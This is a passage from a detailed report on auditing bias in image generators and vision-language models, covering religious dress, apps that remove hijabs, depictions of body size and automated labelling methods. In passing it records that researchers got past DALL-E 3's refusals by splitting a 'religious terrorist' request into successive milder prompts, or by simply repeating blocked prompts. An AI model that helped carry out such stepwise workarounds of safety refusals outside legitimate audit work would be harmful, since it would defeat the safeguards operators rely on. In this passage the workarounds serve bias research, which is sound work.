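Automatic scoring could reinforce the tendency to show people in traditional clothing. Alsudais had CLIP, the similar model ALIGN and the language model GPT-4.1 mini score how well each picture matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing. GPT-4.1 mini's averages were 80.0 out of 100 for these pictures and 74.4 for the others. When Alsudais removed the country from the prompt, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored the other pictures higher. A robe makes "from Jordan" easier to recognise, because someone in jeans could be from anywhere. Selecting pictures by their scores would therefore favour robes, just as it favours wheelchairs in pictures of disabled people.

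An older study shows how easily a researcher can slip from describing clothing to inferring faith. Mubashir (2024), in *The gendered dress of DALL-E 2*, generated four pictures for each of ten Indian occupations, using prompts that didn't mention religion. Many of the workers, especially the men, had Hindu symbols such as threads around the wrist or sacred ash on the forehead. Mubashir found no sign of any minority faith.

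Sacred ash on a nurse's forehead is good evidence that the nurse is Hindu. The evidence is weaker for a salesman in Jaipur, who Mubashir infers is Hindu from a saffron turban, a wrist thread, a neck chain and a saffron cloth in his pocket. Turbans are ordinary regional dress in Rajasthan, the state around Jaipur, and a reader who doubts the inference needs to know which of the four items it depends on. A codebook that listed each item separately would show this.

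Minorities could also be missing from the 40 pictures by chance. By the rule of three, a count of zero in a sample of that size is compatible with a true share as high as about 7%. Four of the pictures showed farmers in rural Punjab, where a Sikh turban would have been a reasonable default because Hindus are a minority on both sides of the India-Pakistan border.

### What prompts about religion produce

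Porikli and Porikli, in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, examined religion using prompts that did not name one. Their audit covered 160 topics, from occupations to life events. They generated about 50 pictures per topic with each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, 16,000 in all, and collected 8,000 more from Google Image Search with the same prompts. Several people discarded distorted or abstract pictures and labelled the rest by eye. They recorded a religion only when one was visible, using the names of common religions as labels. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the labellers.

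For prompts such as "a place of worship", 83% of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed symbols of Christianity. The remaining 17% combines all other religions, so the result doesn't show whether the generator drew mosques more often than Hindu temples, or drew either at all. For prompts about ceremonies, every wedding and 94% of the funerals had a Western setting.

Porikli and Porikli give no Google results for religion, so their study can't show whether this default goes beyond what is common on the web. Their nearest comparison is for attractive places, such as "a beautiful town", where about 62% of Google's pictures were Western, compared with 99% for both generators. If the same holds for places of worship, the generators exaggerate a skew that already exists online.

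The audit also included the prompt "a religious person".

| Label | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux-1 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 66% | 80% |
| Middle Eastern | 30% | 20% |
| Male | 96% | 100% |
| Senior | 84% | 100% |

Women make up about half the followers of any large religion, but they hardly appear in the generated images. This may have little to do with religion, since political prompts also produced mostly men. Stable Diffusion's "communist" people were 96% male and 88% senior, and its "Republicans" were 86% male and 74% senior. The generator seems to draw an older man for most prompts that describe a person by their beliefs.

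The prompt for a terrorist contained no religious word, but the results are relevant here because viewers may associate the people shown with Islam. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, 98% of the people looked Middle Eastern. Porikli and Porikli write that the figure was above 90% for both generators, but their table gives 67% for Flux-1, with the other 33% white. In a much larger set, AlDahoul and colleagues found that none of Stable Diffusion XL's 10,000 "terrorists" looked white, and that they most often looked Middle Eastern.

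The religion an image generator shows by default depends on the word in the prompt. According to *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (2024), Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly all tended to draw "a monk" as an Asian man. An auditor who tested only "a monk" might conclude that generators favour Buddhism, while one who tested only "a place of worship" would conclude that they favour Christianity. Drawing monks as Asian may not be a distortion, since most of the world's monks are probably Buddhists in Asia.

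*Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports its results by faith, including Hinduism, Sikhism and Buddhism. The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of religious people who were terrorists, violent, selfish or disrespectful of women. Because a picture often doesn't reveal a person's faith, they also had the generator name the religion in a description. This gives each person a label, but someone who sees only the picture might not see any religion in it.

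DALL-E 3 most often depicted terrorists as Muslim and violent people as Christian. The figures for the smaller groups are too low to rank them. Sikhs made up 8% of the terrorists and Hindus 4%, a difference of two people in 50 pictures. The researchers also influenced some of the results, because when DALL-E 3 refused to draw a religious terrorist, they asked for a scene of terrorism, then for people, then for religious symbols.

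The study's overall scores are harder to defend. It counted a picture as biased if it referred explicitly to any religion, and a refusal as unbiased. But the prompts asked for a *religious* terrorist, so a generator could avoid a biased result only by ignoring part of the prompt or refusing it. On this measure, 18% of DALL-E 3's results for that prompt were biased, compared with 78% for Stable Diffusion 3, a difference that mainly shows that DALL-E 3 has a filter. One of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures combined Middle Eastern clothing with a Christian cross and a weapon, and a coder would have no correct way to assign that man a single faith.

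The most recent evidence comes from *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), which tested six generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, with prompts that describe two people without saying which one has a certain trait. Each generator drew every scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The generators marked Christians with a cross, Jews with a kippah (a skullcap) and Mormons with a white shirt and tie. The shirt and tie work as a marker only because the prompt mentions a Mormon, and in an audit with neutral prompts a coder would take the same man for an office worker.

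Such symbols are unsurprising in this test, because when a prompt describes a Christian and a Buddhist, the viewer needs some way to tell them apart. The results therefore don't show how the generators would draw a Christian alone. A cross on a chain is also accurate for many Christians. It becomes a stereotype if every Christian in a large set wears one, or if the generator exaggerates the symbols into caricature, which *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (2024) describes as a common fault.

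Park, Min and colleagues found that the four commercial generators assigned the trait in line with a stereotype in 25.9% of photographs and about 44% of comics. These rates pool seven categories, of which religion is one, with ten prompts in English and ten in Korean, so they don't show how often the generators stereotyped any particular faith. Some comics seemed to steer away from prejudice, including one in which an unfriendly Christian made peace with a Buddhist neighbour.

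### How believers judge the pictures

As with wheelchairs, people who know headscarves well notice faults that a count misses. *Grillz on a hijabi* (2025) describes young people, some of them Muslim, who used a generator to design outfits. One pointed out that a woman in a hijab had her fringe showing, although a hijab is supposed to cover the hair. Another complained that requests for a hijab kept producing women with white skin. A third said people in her culture wouldn't wear the make-up in the picture.

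These comments come from a few participants, and other Muslims might disagree, since women wear the hijab in many ways. An auditor could turn the comments into questions for a larger group of raters, such as whether the scarf covers what it should and whether the women vary in skin colour.

*Back to the Communities* (2025) used a more formal rating task, but it grouped its raters by country. Pakistani raters noted that pictures of their country contained no contemporary architecture. They agreed closely with one another, as did the Irish raters, and the researchers suggest that this was because each group consisted of women of similar age. But three raters disagreed about whether a picture of "a person in Nigeria" was demeaning. Nigeria has large Muslim and Christian populations, so grouping raters by nationality can hide disagreements between people of different faiths.

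There is even less evidence for other religions. Evaluations in which Sikhs, Jews, Hindus or Christians judge how current generators depict them are hard to find. The results for these groups are mostly a few percentages from negative prompts, along with examples chosen by researchers, which is too little to say which religion the generators depict worst.

### Apps that removed the hijab

Headshot apps turn a user's selfies into formal portraits. Unlike the generators in most audits, they start from photographs instead of written descriptions, so they can remove religious dress that the user is wearing, a fault that tests using only prompts can't reveal. *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (Moazzam, 2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, reports a test of 25 paid image and headshot platforms with photographs of women in hijabs. Twenty-two removed the hijab and drew hair in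 its place. The other three gave inconsistent results and sometimes kept a distorted or partial covering.

*AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, an article republished by Practice Source, describes the same research but differs in some details. It reports that Moazzam tested more than 25 apps and that every one removed the hijab, with mixed results from only two. In one of these, she saw "a piece of paper somewhere at the head". She uploaded her own selfies over about a year, with a second round of tests several months after the first. Neither account gives the number of pictures.

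Moazzam chose 25 widely used apps, not a random sample, and several may run on the same underlying generator, in which case they would fail together. If the 25 were a random sample, the share of platforms that remove the hijab would probably lie between 69% and 97%. If the selfies all came from one woman, the test also can't show whether the apps treat other women, other styles of hijab or other photographs the same way.

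Even so, the test supports a stronger conclusion than its size suggests, because it compares each image with the uploaded photograph and doesn't need population statistics. If a woman wears a hijab in her selfies and didn't ask the app to remove it, the app should never remove it. A handful of failures would be enough to establish the fault, and the results from 22 platforms show that it is common among the apps tested.

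The cause is less clear. Moazzam suggests that the training data may contain too few women in hijabs. The apps may also be preserving the face and replacing everything around it, since they are meant to swap casual clothes for business clothes. Some of the apps asked users whether to keep their glasses, but none asked about the hijab. Testing the same apps with a Sikh turban, a kippah and a woollen hat would help distinguish these explanations. If the hat disappeared too, the apps would be removing head coverings in general. Adding the hijab to the question about glasses might then solve the problem, provided the generator can draw it properly.

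### How much religious dress to expect

For pictures made from neutral prompts, an auditor needs to know what share of the population wears religious dress, but that figure rarely exists. Many censuses ask about religion, but few ask what people wear. The right figure also depends on the place and the setting. French law bans pupils in state schools from wearing conspicuous religious symbols, so an accurate picture of a French state classroom would show no pupils in headscarves, although accurate pictures of the street outside would include some people wearing them.

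An auditor can still estimate a range for how often headscarves should appear. Suppose that 10% of a country's people are Muslim, half of them are women, and between 20% and 70% of these women wear a headscarf. Then 1 to 3.5% of all people wear one. In a sample of 100 generated people, a generator that matched the lower figure would show no headscarves 37% of the time, compared with 3% for one that matched the upper figure.

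The auditor should also calculate the share of women who wear a headscarf. In the invented country, that share is 2 to 7%. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a photo of a person", only 35% of the people were women. If 7% of those women wore a headscarf, the upper figure for the country, headscarves would appear on about 2.5% of all the people. An auditor who compared that with the country's 3.5% would report a gap in religious dress when the cause was the shortage of women.

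As with disability, labelled photographs of ordinary life can supply a baseline. For the café pictures in Alsudais's study, these photographs could show cafés in Amman or Lahore. Travel and stock photographs would be a poor baseline because photographers may favour traditional dress for the same reason that generators do.

Places of worship raise a different problem because the auditor has to decide what mix would be fair. About three in ten people worldwide are Christian, so a Christian share of 83% is far too high by that standard. Equal shares for five religions would lower the target to 20%. In Poland, however, a place of worship is most likely to be a church, so a generator that usually drew churches for users there would be close to local reality.

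## Body size

Body size varies continuously, unlike the presence of a headscarf, so an auditor who wants to count fat people has to decide where each size category ends. The auditor also usually has to estimate the size of bodies covered by clothes.

### Ways of measuring size

In the simplest method, coders sort people by eye into a few categories, such as underweight, normal weight and overweight. The results depend on how the researchers define the categories. *DebiasPI* (2025), which tests a way of making DALL-E 3's pictures more varied, used body types as its categories and found that only 8% of the people were "endomorphs". That category includes people with a lot of fat or a lot of muscle, so the share of fat people could be anything up to 8%.

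Coders can compare a picture with a drawn figure scale, a row of bodies from very thin to very fat, and pick the closest match. *Decoding Fatphobia* (Warren, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) used ten figures adapted from a scale based on body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Doctors usually class adults with a BMI of 25 or more as overweight and those with 30 or more as obese. On the scale, figures 1 and 2 count as underweight, 3 to 5 as normal, 6 and 7 as overweight, and 8 to 10 as obese.

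Software can also fit a three-dimensional body model to the picture. The most widely used family of models, SMPL, describes a body's shape as

body = average body + b₁·S₁ + b₂·S₂ + …

Each S is a way in which scanned people differ, such as height or girth, and each b is how far the person in the picture differs from the average in that way. A program searches for the pose and b values that best match the picture. The auditor can then calculate waist size or volume from the fitted body.

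*BodyMetric* (2024) fitted a body model learned from thousands of real scans to about 30,000 generated images, though its aim was to score how realistic the bodies looked. The fitted body always has a normal human structure, even when the picture shows a third arm.

A single photograph doesn't show a person's absolute size, which matters for BMI. Among people with the same proportions, weight grows with the cube of height, but BMI divides weight by only the square of height. A program that estimates a man's height as 1.80 metres when it is 1.70 will therefore overestimate his BMI by about 6%. If his BMI were 24, the estimate would be 25.4, which would wrongly classify him as overweight.

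The data used to train these programs can also bias the result. *Controlling Human Shape and Pose in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a commonly used dataset of body shapes, most of which are close to a slim average and very few of which are obese. The researchers added obese shapes to evaluate their method fairly. A fitting program trained without such additions may estimate fat people to be slimmer than they are, and an audit that relied on it would then undercount them.

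### What a face crop leaves out

FairFace and similar programs crop the picture to the face, which removes most of the evidence about body size. Body size can be hard to judge even in the whole picture, because a desk may hide the person from the chest down, or a gardener may be kneeling in loose overalls.

Loose clothes and cropped images can hide a person's body size, so coders need a "can't tell" option, and the auditor has to report how often they used it. If coders can judge only 60 of 100 gardeners and find 3 fat people among them, the share is 5% of those judged, not 3%. Even 5% is too low if fat people are more likely to appear in loose clothes that hide their size. Asking for a full-length photo reduces the problem, but it may make the generator draw fashion models instead of gardeners.

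Some studies use full-body images but don't measure body size. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, asked two generators for full-length photos of people with various traits, including "overweight". Sixty participants, all women or non-binary people, rated 1,200 of the images on eight questions covering skin tone, age, social class and whether the picture was sexualised. None of the questions was about body size, although coders could have judged it without software.

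### "Overweight", "obese" or "fat"

All the common words for large bodies are disputed. "Overweight" implies that there is a correct weight, and "obese" is a medical term that treats size as an illness. Many activists and scholars prefer "fat" as a plain description, like "tall", but other people hear it as an insult.

Warren and colleagues use "fat" as a neutral term. They criticise BMI because its creators used data from white men, but keep its categories because these are widely recognised and the available statistics use them.

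Researchers can unintentionally adopt a judgement about these words. Dinkar and colleagues had GPT-4 list positive, negative and neutral adjectives for their prompts, and the negative ones included "overweight". An auditor can avoid this by describing visible size instead of health in the codebook. As with disability, it also makes sense to test several words in the prompts.

### Insults and compliments

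Warren and colleagues tested whether DALL-E 3 connects body size with moral character. They wrote 40 prompts of the form "photo of a person who is" followed by an adjective, in twenty pairs such as "lazy" and "diligent". They took adjectives from scholarship on moral stereotypes about fatness and added their opposites. DALL-E 3 made 100 images for each prompt, and the 4,000 images showed 4,028 people. Four raters from the research group scored each person on the drawn scale, and the researchers averaged their scores.

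In the table, "fat" combines the study's overweight and obese categories, and "thin" is its underweight category. The first figure in each cell is for the negative adjective and the second for the positive one.

| Pair | Average size | Fat | Thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluttonous / moderate | 6.60 / 3.31 | 52% / 0% | 2% / 24% |
| Immoderate / austere | 4.91 / 3.20 | 23% / 0% | 6% / 25% |
| Greedy / charitable | 4.54 / 2.94 | 12% / 0% | 0% / 57% |
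| Lazy / diligent | 4.58 / 3.17 | 18% / 0% | 5% / 40% |
| Unhealthy / healthy | 3.38 / 3.22 | 14% / 0% | 54% / 46% |
| Bad / good | 3.68 / 3.39 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 28% |
| Poor / wealthy | 2.47 / 3.31 | 0% / 0% | 87% / 20% |
| All twenty pairs | 3.80 / 3.26 | 7% / 0% | 18% / 30% |

The 52% for "gluttonous" corrects an apparent misprint. The published row lists 1% overweight and 42% obese, but it adds up to only 91%. Changing the 1% to 10% brings the row to 100% and fits the study's overall totals.

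The first four pairs in the table account for about three quarters of the overall difference in size. "Gluttonous" is the least surprising, because the word describes overeating. In the other 16 pairs, the people described negatively were on average only 0.18 points larger on a scale from 1 to 10.

Auditors who compare only average body sizes can also miss differences between prompts. The people generated for "unhealthy" and "healthy" had nearly the same average size, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But "unhealthy" produced both very thin and very fat people, while "healthy" produced no fat people.

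DALL-E 3 reversed the pattern for poor people, drawing most of them as very thin. Warren and colleagues call this depiction outdated, especially for the United States, where poverty is now often associated with fatness.

The researchers give no figure for how well the four raters agreed, but they published the images and ratings, so someone else may be able to calculate it. Agreement matters because the study appears to assign weight categories based on the average rating. If three raters give a person a 6 and one gives a 5, the average is 5.75, which the published figures imply counts as normal weight. An average of 2.75 counts as underweight, even if three of the four raters chose 3, which is normal.

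This rounding makes people look thinner in the results than the raters judged them to be. The prompts "good" and "strong-willed" each produced at least one person with an average rating of 5.75. Rounding to the nearest whole number would therefore classify at least two of the 2,023 people in the positive pictures as overweight, where the study reports none. This would hardly change the result for fat people, but it could noticeably reduce the share of thin people.

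### Patients and the population baseline

Warren and colleagues compare their results with US statistics, in which 73% of adults are overweight or obese. Only 3.4% of the people in DALL-E 3's images were, a gap of about 70 percentage points.

*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* tested Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney with the prompt "photo of the face of a patient with" followed by each of 29 diseases. Each generator made 80 pictures per disease, except in a few cases where it refused. Twelve medical researchers rated the pictures. Two of them labelled each picture, and a third joined them if they disagreed. For weight, the kappa between the first two raters was 0.842.

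| Weight | Four generators | General population | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88–96% | 63% | +25 to +33 |
| Overweight | 3–5% | 32% | −27 to −29 |

Even the 3 to 5% figure may be misleadingly high, because obesity was one of the 29 diseases and accounted for about 3.5% of the pictures. If the generators drew most of these patients as overweight, they drew hardly any patients with the other 28 diseases that way.

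The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison population. If 4% of the people a generator depicts look overweight, that is 28 percentage points below the patient study's baseline and 69 points below the figure for US adults.

Neither baseline is right for these pictures. For age, sex and race, the researchers compared the pictures for each disease with people who have it, but for weight they used the general population. Suppose that 54% of people with one disease are overweight and 10% of people with another. A generator that drew 32% of both groups as overweight would match the general population but be off by 22 percentage points for each disease. The study included both type 2 diabetes, where many patients are overweight, and tuberculosis, which often causes weight loss.

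The pictures also showed only faces, and the researchers warn that facial shape may not correspond to BMI, so their weight results need caution. The high kappa doesn't remove this problem, because two raters can agree about a face and both be wrong about the body.

Population statistics classify people by measured or reported weight, while raters judge by appearance. Someone with a BMI of 26 is officially overweight but may look average, so a baseline based on appearance would be lower than the official one. This difference can't explain the whole gap in DALL-E 3's pictures, however. About 42% of US adults are obese, so 3.4% would still be far too low even if raters never noticed anyone who was merely overweight.

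Pooling results across generators could hide further differences. For 15 stigmatised diseases, Bing and Meta drew women as heavier than men and people of colour as heavier than white people, while Midjourney did the opposite in both cases.

### Full-length pictures without a named size

A University of Toronto study avoided the face problem by asking for whole bodies. In *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026) report coding 300 pictures from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for body fat, muscularity, clothing and signs of disability. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, 120 pictures came from the prompt "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and the same prompt for "a male".

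Thin bodies appeared in 87.5% of the pictures of women. Among the pictures of men, 68.4% showed lean bodies and 54.2% showed muscular ones. None of the 300 pictures showed a larger body, although the article also describes people with body fat as only "largely absent". By the rule of three, the true share of larger bodies could be as high as about 1%.

No picture showed a visible disability either. Thibodeau and colleagues contrast this with the roughly 27% of Canadians over 15 who have a disability, but that figure includes invisible disabilities.

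The athletes were even more uniform, with 98.4% lean and 93.4% muscular. This is weaker evidence of distortion, because most distance runners are lean. Shot-putters and heavyweight weightlifters often aren't, so a fair test would compare the pictures with real athletes in each sport.

In *The thinness of GenAI* (2025), Aisha Sobey compared 649 images from nine free generators. None produced a fat or disabled person unless the prompt specified one. Prompts for larger bodies produced images with more mistakes and fewer positive facial expressions than prompts that didn't mention body size. A generator could therefore include more fat people and still portray them badly.

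In *Visual Representations in AI*, Vargas-Veleda, Rodríguez-González and Marauri-Castillo (2025) examined 1,455 pictures of men, women and children in everyday situations. They generated the pictures with a version of DALL-E and Flux 1.

| Bodies shown | DALL-E | Flux 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Men who are slim or muscular | 65% | 97% |
| Women who are slim | 77% | 85% |

The prompts influenced these shares, so they don't show what body sizes appear by default. The researchers asked for fashion models and people at the gym, which favours slim bodies, but also for people "outside the BMI", which should do the opposite. That wording is unclear because everyone has a BMI. The pictures of meals are more informative because they show the same kinds of people eating different food. DALL-E drew overweight people with unhealthy food and never drew an overweight man eating healthily.

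GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model, labelled these pictures by estimating each person's weight and height. The study reports no check of these estimates against human judgements, and small errors can change a person's BMI category. A man who weighs 75 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall has a BMI of 24.5. If the model estimates 80 kilograms and 1.70 metres, his BMI becomes 27.7 and he counts as overweight.

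None of these studies tested the newest products from OpenAI or Google, so the default may have changed.

### Rare by default, more common with insults

Image generators rarely draw fat people when the prompt doesn't mention size or character, and draw them more often when the prompt describes the person's character negatively. These two findings come from different experiments. All 40 prompts that Warren and colleagues used describe a person's character, so their study doesn't measure how often DALL-E 3 draws fat people by default. The evidence on default images comes mainly from the Toronto study and Sobey's.

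An image generator can show fat people more often in response to negative prompts without doing so most of the time. In the study by Warren and colleagues, all 138 fat people came from negative prompts, but they made up only 7% of the people those prompts produced. Someone looking through all the pictures would therefore see fat people only as examples of bad character, even though most of the bad characters were slim.

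Five negative words, "gluttonous", "immoderate", "lazy", "unhealthy" and "greedy", produced 119 of the 138 fat people, while "bad", "immoral" and "sinful" produced none. DALL-E 3 seems to associate fatness with appetite, excess and idleness more than with general wickedness. The link may be broader in older generators, since *Hidden Bias in the Machine* found that 29% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated looked overweight when the prompt included a negative attribute, compared with 7% for positive ones.

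A developer who treated the two findings as one problem could make things worse. If DALL-E 3 stopped drawing fat people for "lazy" and "greedy", its pictures for negative and positive prompts would become more alike, and a test of stereotypes would show an improvement. But if it did the same for every negative prompt, none of the 4,000 pictures would show a fat person. Adding fat people to neutral pictures would not change the picture of the lazy person on the couch.

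### Blocked and rewritten requests

When a user asks for a picture of a fat person, a safety filter may block it. Smith and colleagues call it "censorship bias" when filters selectively suppress or alter pictures of certain groups. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested five generators and found that "an obese person" was among the most censored prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Image Ultra classified the pictures they generated for it as "not safe for work", a label for nudity and other content unsuitable for an office.

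The filter may have misclassified ordinary fat bodies as sexual content, or the generators may have drawn nudity. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Participants in Dinkar and colleagues' study rated pictures from negative prompts, which included "overweight", as more sexualised, although the study gives no separate figure for body size. Sobey also found that requests for larger bodies led to pictures that broke the generators' own content rules. If the generators did draw nudity, loosening the filter would only let more of it through.

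Blocking isn't universal, since all four generators in the patient study drew patients with obesity. DALL-E 3 at first refused several of Warren and colleagues' prompts, including "lazy", "disgusting" and "gross", but repeating the request always worked eventually.

An auditor who repeats blocked requests can still get a distorted count. Suppose a generator draws fat people in 30 of 100 pictures, and its filter blocks half of those 30 but only a tenth of the other 70. The auditor sees 15 fat people among 78 pictures, or 19% instead of 30%. If the auditor then repeats the blocked requests until there are 100 pictures, the share will stay at about 19%, and only a count of the failed requests will show that the filter blocked any pictures.

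A language model that rewrites prompts before they reach the image model could also change a person's size in the image. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reproduces instructions for rewriting DALL-E prompts to vary people's descent and gender. The instructions don't mention varying body size, so a rewriter that followed them could make the people more diverse in race and gender but leave them all thin.

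Prompt rewriting might account for part of the link between gluttony and fatness. If the language model expanded "a person who is gluttonous" into a description of an overweight man at a crowded table, the image model would only be following the rewritten prompt. Alsudais's results for traditional clothing suggest that rewriting can have this kind of effect.

Direct evidence that prompt rewriting softens requests for fat people is harder to find. None of these studies counts how often a rewriter drops "fat" or replaces it with a milder word such as "curvy". Where a generator returns its rewritten prompts, as DALL-E 3 did, an auditor could measure this by requesting several hundred images of a "fat", "obese" or "plus-size" person and checking which of those words remain in the rewritten prompts.

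## Vision-language models as labellers

With a vision-language model, an auditor can add an attribute by writing another question, and audits such as INCLUDE-BENCH already work this way. This seems to remove coverage bias, but the model will also answer questions that nobody has tested it on. A wheelchair classifier usually comes with some test of how well it recognises wheelchairs.

### An open-ended audit, step by step

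An auditor can go further and let a language model choose the attributes, so that nobody has to fix the list in advance. *OpenBias* (2024) introduced a version with three stages:

1. Llama, a language model, reads a caption such as "A picture of a doctor" and lists attributes that a generator might skew. For each, it writes a set of possible answers and a question, such as "What is the gender of the doctor?"
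2. The generator draws pictures from the captions, and the vision-language model LLaVA answers the questions about each picture. It can also answer "unknown".
3. A program tallies the answers and scores how uneven they are, from 0 to 1.

The tally leaves out the "unknown" answers, which can badly distort the result for attributes that are rarely visible. Suppose an audit asks LLaVA "What is this person's religion?" about 100 generated pictures of gardeners. LLaVA answers "Christian" for six people wearing a cross, "Muslim" for two wearing a headscarf and "unknown" for the other 92. The audit then reports 75% Christians and 25% Muslims, based on eight pictures.

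Coverage bias can also return when the language model proposes the attributes. In *OpenBias*, the researchers gave Llama examples from its own earlier output to avoid steering it. The attributes in the published example are gender and age, so this may have reinforced Llama's existing tendencies. A filter then removed every attribute Llama proposed for fewer than 30 captions. About 90 attributes remained for COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The supplement lists people's age, gender and race among them, along with "pizza size" and "elephant size", but not disability, religion or people's body size. Religion did appear on the list for another collection, Flickr30k.

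Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, had GPT-3 propose attributes for each prompt separately. One of their examples includes "ableism", meaning prejudice against disabled people. GPT-3 also writes counterfactual prompts, which are versions of the original that specify the attribute. The generator makes 48 images for each prompt, MiniGPT-v2 answers the same questions about all of them, and a program counts the concepts in the answers. For the imaginary gardeners, the counts might look like this, as percentages of the images:

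| Concept | "A gardener" | "A gardener in a wheelchair" | "A gardener without a disability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 80 | 75 | 78 |
| Standing | 90 | 5 | 88 |
| Wheelchair | 0 | 95 | 0 |

To compare the original with a counterfactual, the program adds up the smaller of the two numbers for each concept and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

similarity to "in a wheelchair" = (75 + 5 + 0) / (80 + 90 + 95) = 0.30

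similarity to "without a disability" = (78 + 88 + 0) / (80 + 90 + 0) = 0.98

The bias score is the average distance of these similarities from their mean, divided by the largest distance possible with two counterfactuals. Here the average distance is 0.34 and the largest possible is 0.50, which gives a score of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score would be 0 only if the default pictures resembled both counterfactuals equally, so the method's baseline is close to equal shares, which makes little sense for wheelchairs.

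Chinchure and colleagues wrote the questions about gender, age and ethnicity by hand. For less common attributes, a program inserted the attribute's name into a template, which for ableism would give something like "What is ableism in the image?" A model can't answer that usefully, so the questions were worst for the attributes without classifiers, where this method is most needed.

Crowd workers agreed with 90% of the attributes that GPT-3 proposed. But GPT-3 proposed only 54% of the attributes that the workers considered relevant, though it proposed 87% of the societal ones, such as gender. An auditor who cares about disability or body size should add it to the list of attributes instead of waiting for a model to suggest it.

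*AutoDebias* (2025), a newer detector, reports 98.7% accuracy for general biases, with 30 images per category. People selected these images to contain only the bias in question and removed ambiguous cases. A test without unbiased images can't show how often the detector raises a false alarm, the error that matters most for rare attributes. The detector also rates several overlapping groups of images and keeps the highest score, which makes false alarms more likely.

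In *MineTheGap* (2025), a language model searches for prompts that expose a generator's biases. The auditor can restrict the search to one type of bias by changing the instructions, which would allow a search for disability bias. However, the method generates only 15 images per prompt. If none of them shows a disabled person, the true share of the generator's images for that prompt that do could still be as high as 18%.

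### What agreement with a classifier can prove

The supplement to *OpenBias* compares LLaVA's answers with FairFace's labels for images that Stable Diffusion XL generated from COCO captions. The two models agreed on gender in 92.8% of cases, age in 72.3% and race in 55.9%. FairFace makes mistakes too, so these figures aren't accuracy rates. The comparison also requires an existing classifier, so people have to check the answers for attributes that lack one, such as religious dress or disability.

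*OpenBias* checked LLaVA's labels against human judgement. People looked at sets of pictures and chose the most common category, and their majority choice matched LLaVA's in 67% of cases. That figure pools many attributes, so it doesn't show whether LLaVA is reliable for any particular one.

Pooling many pictures can average out a model's random labelling errors, but not its consistent ones. Chinchure and colleagues estimated that MiniGPT-v2 answered 18% of questions wrongly. When they simulated random errors at that rate, the bias score changed by only 13%. But if a model consistently mistakes white canes for walking sticks, generating more pictures won't correct the error.

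### Objects that CLIP recognises less often

There is good evidence that vision-language models make consistent errors with equipment for blind people. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP and found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web. Blur and poor lighting account for part of this gap and matter less for generated images.

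Another of their comparisons is more relevant to audits because all its photographs came from blind and low-vision people. CLIP had to choose the right name for each object from a list of 20.

| Type of object | Shown alone | Shown among other items |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by blind and low-vision people | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| All assistive objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |

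Versions trained on more data were generally more accurate, but the gap stayed about the same. A likely reason for the gap is that captions rarely mention assistive objects. In LAION-2B, a training set with 2.3 billion captions, the researchers found about 71,000 mentions of them, or one for every 33,000 captions. After adjusting for the number of names searched for, they found that other objects came up about 16 times as often.

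Object detectors built on CLIP can have the same weakness. One of them, OWL-ViT, gave correctly located assistive objects an average confidence score of 0.016, compared with 0.084 for other objects. Auditors often ignore detections below a confidence threshold, and a threshold of 0.05 would probably remove most correctly detected canes while keeping many correctly detected mugs.

Massiceti and colleagues also tested DALL-E 2, which used CLIP in its training, with ten assistive objects and ten others. Three annotators judged that it had drawn the assistive objects correctly in 18 of 80 pictures and the other objects in 74 of 80. It never drew a valid guide cane and sometimes drew a walking stick instead. A labeller trained on captions similar to the generator's might accept the walking stick as a guide cane, and the audit would count the picture as correct. An auditor therefore can't assume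 that the generator and the labeller make independent mistakes.

The gap narrowed when the researchers gave CLIP five photographs of each object instead of its name. Its accuracy for assistive objects shown alone rose to 86.2%, 2.1 points below its accuracy for other objects. For objects shown among other items, the gap was still 14.6 points. Auditors who use a newer vision-language model could show it a few correct pictures of a device along with the question and test whether this helps.

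### When the question mentions disability

CLIP only matches pictures with phrases, whereas newer models write whole answers and can add things that aren't in the picture. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 of these newer models on 200 synthetic pictures of people at work and in everyday life. Each model described every picture in response to ten prompts. One prompt only asked for a description of the person. The other nine added that the person "may have" a particular kind of disability, such as a hearing or mobility impairment. Pairing each of these nine descriptions with the first one gave 1,800 pairs per model.

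A language model then compared the two descriptions in each pair and recorded whether the mention of disability had led to speculation, stereotypes, pity or a full or partial refusal. The table shows results for six of the models. Its last column gives the rate of speculation after the researchers told the models to be factual and neutral and avoid assumptions.

| Model | Speculation | Refusal | Speculation with the added instruction |
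|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
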